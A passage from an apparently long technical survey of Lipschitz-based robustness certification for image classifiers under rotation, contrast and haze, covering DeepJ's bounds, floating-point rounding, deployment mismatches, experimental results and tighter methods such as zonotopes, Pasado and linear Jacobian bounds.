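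The last step compares the largest norm of any matrix within the ranges with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest norm of any Clarke Jacobian. The ranges contain every Clarke Jacobian, so the largest norm within them is at least the Lipschitz constant. For the ℓ∞ norm, DeepJ's row sums give the largest norm within the ranges exactly, and column sums do the same for the ℓ1 norm.

The ℓ2 norm is less convenient, even for an ordinary matrix. Power iteration, a common way to compute it, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and approaches the norm from above. It also adds the rounding error of each step to the result. For one CIFAR10 network, this takes 19.5 seconds,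 compared with tens of hours in exact rational arithmetic.

### Rounding inside the tool

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of nearly every operation. The standard version of DeepJ assumes exact arithmetic. Laurel and colleagues also built a version that accounts for rounding, and compared the two without splitting. The relative difference between the bounds was less than 10⁻¹⁰ on all three networks and all six perturbations, and the rounding-aware version took up to 4.1 times as long.

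A change that small is negligible compared with the excess from interval arithmetic, which nearly doubled the bound even in the toy network. Rounding is therefore very unlikely to have made the published bounds wrong. The same may not be true of other networks, particularly ones in which very large numbers nearly cancel.

Laurel and colleagues claim that the rounding-aware version covers all rounding modes and all orders in which a computer might perform the operations. They base this version on a technique that Miné published in 2004. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives reason to doubt that it covers all orders.

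Suppose a program adds a thousand ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, the result is 1,000. If the program adds 2⁵³ first, rounding removes each 1, because the next larger number in this format is 2⁵³ + 2. The result is then 0. Interval arithmetic that follows the first order gives a range around 1,000, which contains the exact sum but not the 0 from the second order.

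Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic has this weakness in general, and that the weakness remains when Miné's technique is used to widen the ranges slightly in the way an earlier verifier did. If DeepJ applies the technique in the same way, its claim is too strong. They also prove that interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if the deployed network always performs its operations in one known order and the interval arithmetic follows that order with the same number format.

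### Rounding in the deployed network

DeepJ's bound describes an ideal network with exact arithmetic. A network that runs in floating point has no useful Lipschitz constant, because its scores change in tiny steps, as pixel values do after 8-bit rounding. Even if L is calculated exactly, a certificate for the deployed network must allow for the rounding error in its scores.

Murray tested whether the slack in a typical Lipschitz bound is large enough to absorb this difference. The test used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact rational arithmetic, has a machine-checked proof, and covers pixel changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. Murray found false certificates for all three ordinarily trained networks, but only for changes of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual sizes, a search among 8-bit images found no false certificates.

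The result changed when Murray altered the weights by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The altered CIFAR10 network had 370 such images. Calculating L more carefully would not have helped, because the error was in the scores, not the slopes.

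Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden components that react to the number format or the order of operations. On a graphics processor, one network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the manipulations. They did not test DeepJ, but it also analyses the ideal network.

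Both results mainly concern networks from an untrusted source. Murray's evidence suggests that rounding rarely matters for an ordinarily trained network, although only a calculation can show that it doesn't matter for a particular one.

Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. The same reasoning works for an angle or a contrast level. Let δ be a bound, valid over the whole parameter range, on how far any deployed score can be from the score that the exact formulas give. Let m be the margin that the deployed network shows for the original image, and d the change in the parameter. The exact margin for the original image is at least m − 2δ, since each of the two scores can be off by δ. Changing the parameter lowers it by at most 2Ld, and returning to the deployed scores costs another 2δ. The class therefore stays the same if

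m > 2Ld + 4δ.

In the toy network, m is about 0.72 and L is 0.85, so the certificate for contrast levels up to 0.1 holds as long as δ is at most 0.13. Rounding errors in a network of that size are far below this limit.

Allowing for rounding error can sharply reduce the share of images certified for larger networks, because worst-case error bounds grow from layer to layer. Murray reports that the share fell from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST and from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR10. Running the same network in double precision and measuring the actual rounding error raised the CIFAR10 figure to 33.0%.

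Murray's theorem works with a local Lipschitz constant, but it covers only fully connected networks and changes to the pixels. It also requires activations that cause no rounding, a condition that ReLU meets but tanh does not. A version for rotation would need additional error bounds for sine, cosine and the interpolation.

Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but wrote the certifier in Python without a machine-checked proof. DeepJ's proofs are only on paper, and its C++ code has no formal verification. A practical reason to use a proof checker is that it would have rejected the branch theorem, which is missing a condition on f₀.

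### When the deployed code computes a different perturbation

The certified formula and the deployed image library can differ by far more than rounding error. The table gives the largest possible difference in a single pixel for some common cases.

| Difference from the certified formula | Largest change in a pixel |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.002 |
| Rotation by 18° about a pixel half a unit off-centre in each direction | 0.29 |
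| Contrast level 0.5, stretched around a brightness of 0.13 instead of 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Nearest-neighbour instead of bilinear interpolation | 0.75 |
| White instead of black outside the image | 1 |

Rotating off-centre is an easy mistake to make, because the centre of a 28 by 28 image lies between pixels. The mistake shifts the rotated image by 0.18 pixels in one direction and 0.13 in the other. The change is largest for a black pixel surrounded by white ones, which keeps a weight of 0.82 × 0.87 = 0.71 after the shift, so it brightens by 0.29. The figure for interpolation comes from the middle of a cell with one white and three black corners. Bilinear interpolation gives 0.25 there, while nearest-neighbour interpolation can give 1.

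The order of normalisation and rotation can also matter. Normalising before or after a bilinear rotation gives the same result inside the image, because the four interpolation weights add up to 1. But a program that normalises first and then fills the empty corners with 0 makes them dark grey instead of black. For MNIST, a normalised value of 0 corresponds to a brightness of 0.1307.

The bound L doesn't cover such differences, because it limits how fast the scores change only along the curve of images that the certified formula produces, and the deployed image usually lies off that curve. Covering them requires a second bound, K, on how fast the scores change with the pixels. If no deployed pixel differs from the formula's value by more than e, the scores differ by at most K · e, which is included in δ. K must hold for all images within e of the curve, so computing it requires one of the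 tools for regions of pixel space.

For the toy network, multiplying the norms of the two layers gives K = 4. With δ limited to 0.13, the certificate tolerates a pixel difference of about 0.03. This is enough for 8-bit rounding, but not for most of the other differences in the table. If the difference is large, it is better to rewrite p to match the deployed library and compute a new bound. If the library uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, no Lipschitz bound exists and the certificate requires enumeration.

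### Auditing a claimed bound

- Get the complete formula for the perturbation, including the rotation centre, interpolation, fill value and order of steps, together with the image, the network and the parameter range. Check whether angles are in radians or degrees.
- At every place where the program switches formulas, check that the two formulas give the same value. Look for conditions that depend on rounded numbers.
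- Check that every smooth operation has a continuous derivative over its computed range, and that no divisor's range contains 0.
- With two parameters, confirm that each pass used the full range of both. If the tool split the region, confirm that the pieces leave no gaps and that the reported bound is the largest.
- Evaluate the scores at many pairs of nearby parameter values and divide the change in the scores by the change in the parameter. A ratio clearly above L, by more than rounding can explain, disproves the bound. Finding none doesn't prove it.
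- Ask whether the tool rounds outwards at every step, including in sine, cosine and the printed result.
- Compare images from the deployed library with images from the certified formula at many parameter values. The largest difference found shows the least allowance that the certificate needs, but a guarantee requires a proven limit.
- Record the number format, hardware, software version and batch size of the deployed network. If any of these changes, check the rounding allowance again.
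- Find out which parts have a machine-checked proof and whether this includes the program that produced the number.

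## Which networks have been analysed, and what the numbers certify

DeepJ's rules cover most layers in use today, but Laurel and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds for only six small image classifiers. These bounds are up to several orders of magnitude smaller than those from the simple method they used for comparison. For rotation, however, the bounds, though sound, are still so large that they can typically guarantee a prediction only for angles too small to change a single pixel in an ordinary image file.

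### Networks that the rules admit

DeepJ accepts any function that a program builds in finitely many steps from its inputs and constants. The steps can be additions, multiplications, divisions, branches that agree where they meet, and smooth functions from a fixed list: sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm, square root, sigmoid and tanh. Common network layers fit as follows:

- Fully connected and convolutional layers consist of sums and products with constants.
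- A ReLU is a branch, and sigmoid and tanh are on the list.
- Max-pooling is a series of branches, since max(a, b) returns a if a − b > 0 and b otherwise.
- Residual networks add a layer's input to its output, which is just another sum.
- Attention, the characteristic layer of transformers, replaces each input with a weighted average. It calculates the weights from the inputs themselves, using products, exponentials and a division.

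*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) studies local Lipschitz constants because standard dot-product attention has no global one. DeepJ's rules would still give a finite bound over a limited range, because the divisor is a sum of exponentials and never reaches 0, but the bound would be loose. For example, if attention weights two items whose relevance scores both lie between 0 and 1, the first item's weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic gives [0.18, 1.36] because it treats the numerator and denominator as independent, even though no weight can exceed 1.

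Laurel and colleagues did not test residual networks or transformers. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), a monograph that covers DeepJ and related tools, reports that existing implementations are often too slow for transformers or run out of memory, and that the methods that could scale to very large models give bounds too loose to be useful.

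### The six networks tested

Laurel and colleagues trained three network designs on each of the MNIST and CIFAR10 datasets. The neuron counts in the table follow from the layer sizes listed in their paper.

| Design | Layers | Neurons, MNIST | Neurons, CIFAR10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7 | 2,026 | 2,026 | 98.3% | 56.7% |
| Medium convolutional | 4 | 4,814 | 6,254 | 99.0% | 67.3% |
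| Large convolutional | 7 | 48,074 | 62,474 | 99.5% | 79.6% |

All six networks use only ReLU activations, and none contains pooling. The paper reports a Lipschitz bound for only one tanh network, the toy example with two pixels.

Laurel and colleagues trained the networks in an ordinary way. They shifted the training images at random and mirrored some of the CIFAR10 images, but they describe no step to keep the Lipschitz constants small. The results therefore show what DeepJ can certify for networks that were not designed to be certified.

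### The experiment

For each dataset, Laurel and colleagues took 100 test images, the first ten correctly classified from each of the ten classes. They used 17 range sizes for each perturbation, from 0.00006 to 0.63 for haze and contrast and from 0.0018 to 18 degrees in either direction for rotation. They ran DeepJ on each range both whole and split into 2, 5, 9 or 25 pieces.

The tests on pairs of perturbations used one image per class and six range sizes, with up to nine pieces per parameter. The computer had a 14-core processor and 256 GB of memory.

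Their plots show the bound averaged over the images. This average is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't a valid bound for every image, because some have a larger constant. Certifying an image requires the bound computed for that image.

### A baseline that DeepJ cannot lose to

Since no earlier tool could analyse the whole composition, Laurel and colleagues compared DeepJ with a product of three constants:

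(local constant of p) × (global constant of n) × (global constant of f).

DeepJ supplies the first factor. The second is 3.25 for MNIST and 5.02 for CIFAR10, the reciprocal of the smallest standard deviation used in the normalisation. The third comes from a tool that Gouk, Frank and colleagues developed in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) to limit a network's Lipschitz constant during training. The tool multiplies the constants of the layers. *MaxGain* (2018) explains that the constant of a layer of weights in the ℓ∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute weights for any one neuron, and that common activations and pooling operations have a constant of 1.

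In the toy network, DeepJ bounds the slope of the perturbation by 0.62. Each neuron has two weights of size 1, so each of the two layers has a constant of 2. The baseline bound is therefore 0.62 × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.5, while DeepJ's bound is 0.84 and the true constant is 0.43.

The product grows quickly in larger networks. If a neuron has 512 inputs and weights of size 0.02, the absolute values of its weights add up to about 10, and six layers of such neurons multiply the bound by about a million.

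DeepJ avoids much of this growth. If a ReLU is off over the whole range, its slope is 0 and the neuron drops out of the calculation. Opposite effects can also cancel. For example, if a neuron subtracts one pixel from another and both brighten at a rate between 0.9 and 1, DeepJ computes a derivative between −0.1 and 0.1, while the sum of absolute weights gives 2. Both advantages shrink as the range grows, because more ReLUs could be either on or off and the slopes become less certain. The bounds in the experiment accordingly rise with the size of the perturbation.

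Laurel and colleagues report that DeepJ was more precise than the baseline in all cases. For these networks, DeepJ's bound can never exceed the baseline, apart from rounding, because the baseline's limit holds at every layer. If every input to a layer has a derivative between −D and D, then the derivative of each neuron is at most D times the sum of its absolute weights in absolute value, and the ReLU cannot increase it. The experiment therefore measures how much DeepJ gains over a crude method, but not how close it comes to the true constant. The paper reports no lower limit for comparison, which the largest slope at a sample of angles would have given.

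### How large the bounds are

The bounds vary so much that Laurel and colleagues plot them on logarithmic axes, where the highest marks reach 10¹². The table gives the lowest value marked on the vertical axis of each plot. The smallest bounds, which belong to the narrowest ranges, can be somewhat lower than this value because the marks are one or two powers of ten apart.

| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation (per radian) |
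|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 10³ | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |
| MNIST, medium | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
| MNIST, large | 10² | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| CIFAR10, medium | 10 | 10² | 10⁶ |
| CIFAR10, large | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁹ |

Contrast has much larger bounds than haze on MNIST, although it changes individual pixels more slowly at low levels. The likely reason is the black background. A black pixel stays black at every contrast level, so its true slope is 0. But its value before clipping starts at 0 and falls as α increases, so on any range that includes α = 0, DeepJ has to cover both the clipped and unclipped cases and gives the pixel a slope range of about [−0.5, 0]. The network's weights then add up this uncertainty over hundreds of background pixels. Splitting the range doesn't help, because the first piece always contains α = 0. A simple remedy is to treat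 black and white pixels as constants, which is valid because contrast change never alters them.

Rotation has a similar problem at θ = 0, where most pixels near an edge have a kink. With 5, 9 or 25 equal pieces, the middle piece contains this angle, and with two, both pieces meet there. The reported bound is the largest over all pieces, so it always includes the uncertainty at the unrotated image.

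The table also shows why comparing networks by these bounds is risky. For rotation, the large CIFAR10 network has bounds roughly a thousand times those of the medium one, and it is also more accurate. It has seven layers instead of four, and interval arithmetic loses precision at each layer, so the difference may come mainly from the method and not from the networks.

### Run times

The next table gives the median time in seconds to analyse all 100 images for one range. The last column gives the baseline's time, almost all of which is spent bounding the rotation itself.

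| Network | Contrast | Rotation | Rotation, 25 pieces | Baseline for rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.8 | 15.7 | 208 | 14 |
| MNIST, medium | 0.6 | 14.9 | 150 | 14 |
| MNIST, large | 10.5 | 24.8 | 380 | 14 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 4.3 | 71.4 | 853 | 66 |
| CIFAR10, medium | 0.9 | 70.0 | 532 | 66 |
| CIFAR10, large | 14.7 | 83.7 | 881 | 66 |

Analysing haze takes about as long as analysing contrast. On the large CIFAR10 network, rotation takes less than a second per image without splitting and about nine seconds with 25 pieces. Without splitting, interpolation takes roughly four fifths of the time, before the network is involved. The ranges for the rotated pixels depend only on the image and the angles, so anyone analysing several networks on the same images could compute them once and reuse them.

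For haze followed by rotation on the large CIFAR10 network, the median time over ten images was 50 seconds without splitting and 702 seconds with splitting into 81 rectangles. Accounting for rounding would increase these times.

### Undecided branches

DeepJ is much slower in the worst case, because it has to evaluate both sides of a branch whenever the range leaves the condition undecided, while an ordinary run follows only one. With branches nested ten deep, an ordinary run makes ten decisions and evaluates one formula, while DeepJ may have to evaluate 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Laurel and colleagues therefore give an upper limit on DeepJ's running time that grows exponentially with the number of operations in an ordinary run.

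ReLUs don't cause this growth if the program joins the two results immediately, since one of them is 0. Interpolation is harder because each cell of the pixel grid has its own formula. For a corner pixel of a CIFAR10 image and a rotation range of ±0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the interval calculation gives 16 cells that could contain the source position. At ±0.32 radians it gives 121, some of them outside the image.

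Laurel and colleagues observed the slowdown for rotation beyond ±0.1 radians. Without splitting the rotation range, the slowest run on the large CIFAR10 network took 735 seconds, nearly nine times the median but still far below the theoretical worst case. Splitting can save time, because more branches can be decided over narrower ranges. With the range split into five pieces, the slowest run took 475 seconds.

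### Turning a bound into a certificate

In the ℓ∞ norm, changing the parameter by d shrinks the margin m by at most 2 · L · d, so the prediction is safe if

m > 2 · L · d, or equivalently d < m/(2L).

If L instead bounds the change in the scores in the ℓ2 norm, the 2 becomes √2, as in the formula that Brau and colleagues give. They also point out that a large margin alone does not prove robustness, since an ordinary network may lose it within a very short distance. The certified distance depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so if L is small but training did not account for the margin, the certificates are correct but close to zero.

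The certified change also cannot exceed the range for which L holds, but widening that range can raise L enough to shrink the certificate. Suppose the margin m is 5, and L is 100 for contrast levels up to 0.01 and 400 for levels up to 0.1. For the first range, m/(2L) is 0.025, but the bound holds only up to 0.01, so the certified change is 0.01. For the second, the certified change is only 0.00625. The certificate is largest when the upper limit of the range is about equal to m/(2L).

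DeepJ's output gives more information than the single number L. In the toy network, the first score's derivative lies in [−0.01, 0.19] and the second's in [−0.84, 0.012]. The first score can therefore fall at a rate of at most 0.01 and the second can rise at a rate of at most 0.012, so the first score's lead of 0.72 shrinks by at most 0.0022 over the whole range. The test with 2L does not use the direction in which each score changes, so it allows for a loss of 0.17.

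The value ranges can also show, without any derivatives, that the predicted class does not change. In the same example, the first score stays above 0.88 and the second below 0.24, so the network predicts the first class at every level in the range.

### What the published sizes would certify

Laurel and colleagues did not combine their bounds with margins, so the following figures are illustrations, not results from their experiment. They are based on a margin of 5, which is a confident prediction because softmax then makes the top class at least 148 times as likely as any other.

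| Bound L | Certified change with a margin of 5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 (the widest contrast range tested) |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 10⁴ | 0.00025 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0000025, or 0.00014 degrees for rotation |
| 10⁹ | 0.0000000025, or 0.00000014 degrees for rotation |

A bound of 100 is at the low end for contrast on the medium CIFAR10 network. It would certify a small but real change in contrast if it still holds at a level of 0.025. The lowest bounds come from much narrower ranges, so the change actually certified would probably be smaller.

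On the same network, 10⁶ is at the lower end of the scale for rotation. Each pixel of a CIFAR10 image changes by at most 31 per radian, so rotating the image by 0.00014 degrees changes each pixel by less than 0.0001. Saving an image as an 8-bit file rounds away any change below about 0.002, so the saved image would be identical to the original.

A rotation must reach at least 0.0036 degrees to change any stored pixel of a CIFAR10 image. With a margin of 5, certifying a rotation of that size requires a bound below about 40,000 per radian. All the average rotation bounds plotted for CIFAR10 are above 100,000, even for the narrowest ranges and with 25 pieces. The medium MNIST network comes closest, with bounds of around 100,000, and would need a margin of about 15.

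The networks may be much less sensitive than these bounds imply. If a score changed by 20 between 0 and 18 degrees, its average slope would be about 63 per radian. The steepest slope is larger than the average, but the experiment gives no evidence that it is near a million. Tighter analyses can reduce such bounds, and certifying the class directly doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

### Ranges without stationary points

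The sign of a derivative range can also show where a score is highest and lowest. A stationary point is a parameter value at which the Clarke Jacobian contains zero, and every peak or trough of a score inside the parameter range is one. If DeepJ's range for a score's derivative excludes 0, the score has no stationary point in the parameter range. It therefore rises or falls throughout, and its highest and lowest values are at the two ends.

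Singh and colleagues describe how a program searching for the best input can skip any region whose derivative range excludes 0, because the optimum cannot lie inside it. Such a range doesn't certify a classification, however, because the correct class's score may fall steadily until another class overtakes it.

Laurel and colleagues measured how large a range they could certify in this way for the score of the correct class. The table gives the average over 100 images, with rotation in radians.

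| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.00097 | 0.0020 | 0.000067 |
| MNIST, medium | 0.0078 | 0.018 | 0.0013 |
| MNIST, large | 0.00013 | 0.00076 | 0.000019 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 0.000062 | 0.000075 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR10, medium | 0.0042 | 0.0040 | 0.000044 |
| CIFAR10, large | 0.0000044 | 0.0000047 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The paper attributes the smaller certified sizes for rotation to the interpolation that rotation uses, and the larger sizes on MNIST to its smaller images. The experiments also included seven fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with three to nine layers and 30 neurons in each hidden layer. The certified size fell as layers were added, for all three perturbations. This fits the explanation that the ranges loosen at each layer, although deeper networks may also have more stationary points.

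On MNIST, contrast does better than haze in this test, although its Lipschitz bounds are worse. This may be because the test counts each piece separately, whereas a Lipschitz bound depends only on the worst piece, which for contrast is the one that contains α = 0. On pieces where α is always above 0, DeepJ can prove that a black pixel stays clipped, so the pixel's slope is exactly 0.

The sizes are totals, so they look more favourable than they are. Laurel and colleagues cut each candidate range into 25 pieces, added up the widths of the pieces whose derivative range excluded 0, and took the largest total over 20 candidate ranges. The certified pieces need not be next to each other or include the unperturbed image.

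The average of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ for the large CIFAR10 network is smaller than the width of any single piece. The narrowest rotation range tested was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ radians wide, so its pieces were 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ wide. Over 100 images, that average corresponds to a total of about five such pieces, so DeepJ certified nothing for at least 95 of the images.

The kink at θ = 0 cannot explain this, because it affects only the middle piece. In the other 24 pieces of the narrowest range, no source position crosses a grid line, so a precise calculation should give almost exact pixel slopes. The results suggest that DeepJ's rotation code still includes neighbouring cells when a source position is very close to a grid line, or loses precision in some other way that a better implementation could avoid.

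## Getting tighter bounds

An interval records the smallest and largest values of a quantity but not how it varies with other quantities. Methods that keep some of this information can give bounds thousands of times smaller than interval bounds, but their published tests cover haze and regions of pixel space, not rotation or contrast.

### Relationships that intervals lose

One layer with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, use a network with two inputs, x and y, that both range from 0 to 1. With rounded weights, the neurons receive

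u = 0.707(x + y),  v = 0.707(y − x).

Each neuron applies SoftPlus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope is the sigmoid σ. The first output is 0.707 times the difference between the two results, so its slope with respect to x is

½σ(u) + ½σ(v).

Here u ranges over [0, 1.41] and v over [−0.71, 0.71], so σ(u) lies in [0.50, 0.80] and σ(v) in [0.33, 0.67]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.42, 0.74] for the slope. The slope could reach the lower end only if u = 0 and v = −0.71 together, but u is 0 only when x and y are both 0, which makes v 0 too. The true range is [0.50, 0.67], about half as wide.

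Dual intervals also give loose bounds when the chain rule is applied, because they don't track the relationship between a value and its derivative. For tanh(x²) with x between 0 and 1, the dual interval of x² is [0, 1] + [0, 2]ε, and the slope of tanh lies in [0.42, 1]. Multiplying the ranges gives an upper bound of 2 on the derivative, while the true maximum is 1.11. The bound is too high because it combines the largest slope of tanh, which occurs at x = 0, with the largest derivative of x², which occurs at x = 1.

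Each layer starts from the widened ranges of the layer before, so the losses multiply with depth.

Using the derivative ranges to narrow the value ranges tightens the final bound. In the toy network with two pixels, the first hidden neuron receives p + q, which is 1.158 at the middle contrast level of 0.05. DeepJ's derivative range for this input is [−0.43, 0.37], so it can change by at most 0.43 × 0.05 = 0.022 on either side. Its value therefore lies in [1.136, 1.180], a quarter of the width of DeepJ's [1.05, 1.22]. Doing this before every tanh lowers the final bound from 0.845 to 0.77 and requires only one extra ordinary run, at the middle level. The method also works for functions with kinks, because the mean value theorem holds for Clarke Jacobians. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses that version of the theorem in one of its proofs.

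### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of how quantities vary together. It writes each quantity as

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …,

where c and the g's are fixed numbers and each e, called a noise symbol, can take any value from −1 to 1. Quantities that depend on the same input share its symbols. If x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, then x − x is exactly 0. Sums and multiplications by fixed weights lose nothing.

A nonlinear function needs an approximation. For a function that curves in one direction, the method takes the straight line through the two ends of its graph, shifts it halfway towards the curve, and adds a new noise symbol for the remaining error. For example, let α = 0.05 + 0.05e₁, so that the contrast level ranges from 0 to 0.1. The factor 1/(1 − α) becomes about

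1.054 + 0.056e₁ + 0.0015e₂.

The error term is tiny, and the result still varies with α through e₁.

In the two-neuron example, e₁ belongs to x and e₂ to y. Increasing x raises σ(u) but lowers σ(v), so the e₁ terms almost cancel:

0.57 − 0.01e₁ + 0.07e₂ + 0.02e₃ + 0.007e₄.

Adding up the absolute coefficients gives a range of about [0.46, 0.68], much closer to the true [0.50, 0.67] than the interval result.

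Laurel and colleagues compared zonotopes with DeepJ's intervals on MNIST networks under haze, averaging over 1,000 images. The zonotope bounds were up to 6 times smaller with three layers, 31 times with four and 216 times with five. On a network with 4,106 neurons, they were up to 11,850 times smaller but took 0.58 seconds per image instead of 0.12. The advantage nearly disappeared for haze levels below 0.001, where intervals lose little precision.

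These networks all used SoftPlus, which has no kinks. Haze is also smooth, and the method's language has no branches. A version for rotation would have to join the zonotopes from two neighbouring cells, and simply joining them into ranges would discard the relationships between variables that the zonotopes were used to preserve.

### Pasado

Zonotopes lose precision at every nonlinear operation, and derivatives contain many of these operations. The quotient rule alone has four. Pasado, which Laurel and colleagues presented in 2023, approximates each differentiation rule as a whole, adding one error term instead of several.

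For example, by the chain rule, the derivative of tanh(x²) is (1 − tanh²(a)) · b, where a = x² lies in [0, 1] and b = 2x lies in [0, 2].

1. Pasado evaluates the expression on a grid of points and fits a plane to the results by linear regression. A suitable plane here is −0.6a + 0.75b + 0.27.
2. It finds the largest gap between the plane and the expression. For fixed a, the gap changes linearly with b, so the extremes lie at b = 0 or b = 2. Along those two edges only a varies, and a root-finding routine locates any further candidates. The largest gap is about 0.33.
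3. It substitutes the zonotopes for a and b. With x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, these are a = 0.375 + 0.5e₁ + 0.125e₂ and b = 1 + e₁. The result is 0.795 + 0.45e₁ − 0.075e₂ + 0.33e₃, which is at most 1.65.

The bound falls from 2 to 1.65, while the true maximum is 1.11. The regression affects only precision, because any plane gives a sound result as long as the error term covers the largest gap.

For the product rule, the gap is linear in each of the four variables separately, so checking the 16 corners of their ranges is enough. The quotient rule also requires solving some cubic equations.

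Pasado can apply the same idea to plain intervals by finding the exact smallest and largest values of a rule over the ranges of its inputs. For the dark pixel in the toy network, this narrows the slope range from [−0.43, −0.25] to the exact [−0.37, −0.30]. The light pixel's range stays at [0.40, 0.62] because the rule still treats the numerator and denominator as independent. Using this quotient rule in DeepJ would lower the toy bound from 0.845 to 0.78. Rewriting the contrast formula so that α occurs once gives a bound of 0.67.

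Pasado keeps a zonotope and an interval for every quantity and uses the narrower range. Laurel and colleagues prove that its derivative bounds are never looser than those of interval arithmetic. The bounds have no such guarantee against ordinary zonotopes, but in a test on financial formulas, Pasado's range lay strictly inside the zonotope range in 263 of 270 cases.

The Lipschitz tests used only haze and only MNIST, with four fully connected networks and three convolutional ones. Pasado supports activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, but not the ReLU, so the tested networks had no kinks either. The table gives average run times in seconds for the convolutional networks, which were tested on 30 images.

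| Network | Intervals | Zonotopes | Pasado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 5.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Large | 115 | 212 | 191 |

On the large network, Pasado's bounds were up to 2,750 times smaller than those from zonotopes, and Pasado was slightly faster because it tracked fewer noise symbols. But the zonotope bounds reached about 2 × 10¹¹, and the axis in Laurel and colleagues' plot starts at around 10⁷. With a margin of 5, a bound of 10⁷ certifies a change in haze of only 0.00000025. A large ratio between two upper bounds is therefore little evidence that the smaller one is useful.

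Pasado's code also assumes exact arithmetic, so a certificate would need a version that rounds outwards.

### Linear bounds on the Clarke Jacobian

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* handles ReLU networks, including at points where they aren't differentiable. It treats the calculation of the Clarke Jacobian as a second network attached to the first. The original network gives a range for each neuron's input, which determines the possible ReLU slopes. The second network starts with the last layer's weights and works back towards the input, multiplying by the ReLU slopes and weights at each layer. It outputs the norm of the Jacobian, which linear relaxation bounds from above.

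The difficult step multiplies an entry J of the Jacobian so far by a ReLU slope s. If the neuron is always on or always off, s is 1 or 0 and the product is already linear in J. If the neuron could be either, s can be anything from 0 to 1, and sJ lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). Suppose J itself lies between L and U. If L and U have the same sign, these limits are straight lines. If L is negative and U positive, both limits bend at 0, and the method replaces them with the tightest possible lines:

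L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ sJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For J between −1.5 and 1.5, this gives (J − 1.5)/2 ≤ sJ ≤ (J + 1.5)/2. RecurJac uses horizontal lines at −1.5 and 1.5 in this case. At J = 1, the true range of sJ is [0, 1], the sloping lines give [−0.25, 1.25], and RecurJac gives [−1.5, 1.5]. Over the whole range of J, the sloping lines enclose exactly half the area that the horizontal lines do. Replacing the sloping lines with horizontal ones makes the method equivalent to RecurJac.

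The sloping lines also preserve the dependence of sJ on J. If a later step subtracts J from sJ, as can happen in a residual network, the sloping lines bound the absolute difference by 1.5, which is exact. The horizontal lines give 3 because their bounds on sJ don't vary with J, so the subtraction can't account for the J that both terms share.

The table gives the average bounds over 100 images, in the ℓ∞ norm for regions of pixel space.

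| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 |

The gain over RecurJac is less than twofold for the smallest of these networks and 28-fold for the last. On a network small enough for LipMIP to compute the Lipschitz constant exactly, the constant was 12.13 and the linear bound was 12.28.

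Branch and bound can tighten the result further. It picks a neuron that could be on or off, bounds the two cases separately, and keeps the larger bound. It then repeats this for whichever remaining case has the loosest bound. With a 60-second limit, this lowered the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397. It lowered the bound for the convolutional one only from 5,473 to 5,459, because thousands of neurons are undecided and each split settles just one.

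### From pixel regions to an angle

The method needs no new theory for haze, or for contrast with β as the parameter, because an extra first layer can express either transformation. For example, haze levels from 0 to 0.2 form a one-dimensional region of radius 0.1 centered at 0.1.

For rotation, the neuron ranges must hold for every rotated image in the range of angles. One way to ensure this is to start from linear bounds on each pixel in terms of the angle θ. The backward calculation also needs a final multiplication. If J_k is a score's slope with respect to pixel k, and r_k is the rate at which that pixel changes per radian, the score's slope with respect to θ is the sum of J_k · r_k over all pixels.

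Both factors vary with the angle. For J between L and U and r between a and b, the product (U − J)(r − a) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear upper bound:

J · r ≤ U · r + a · J − a · U.

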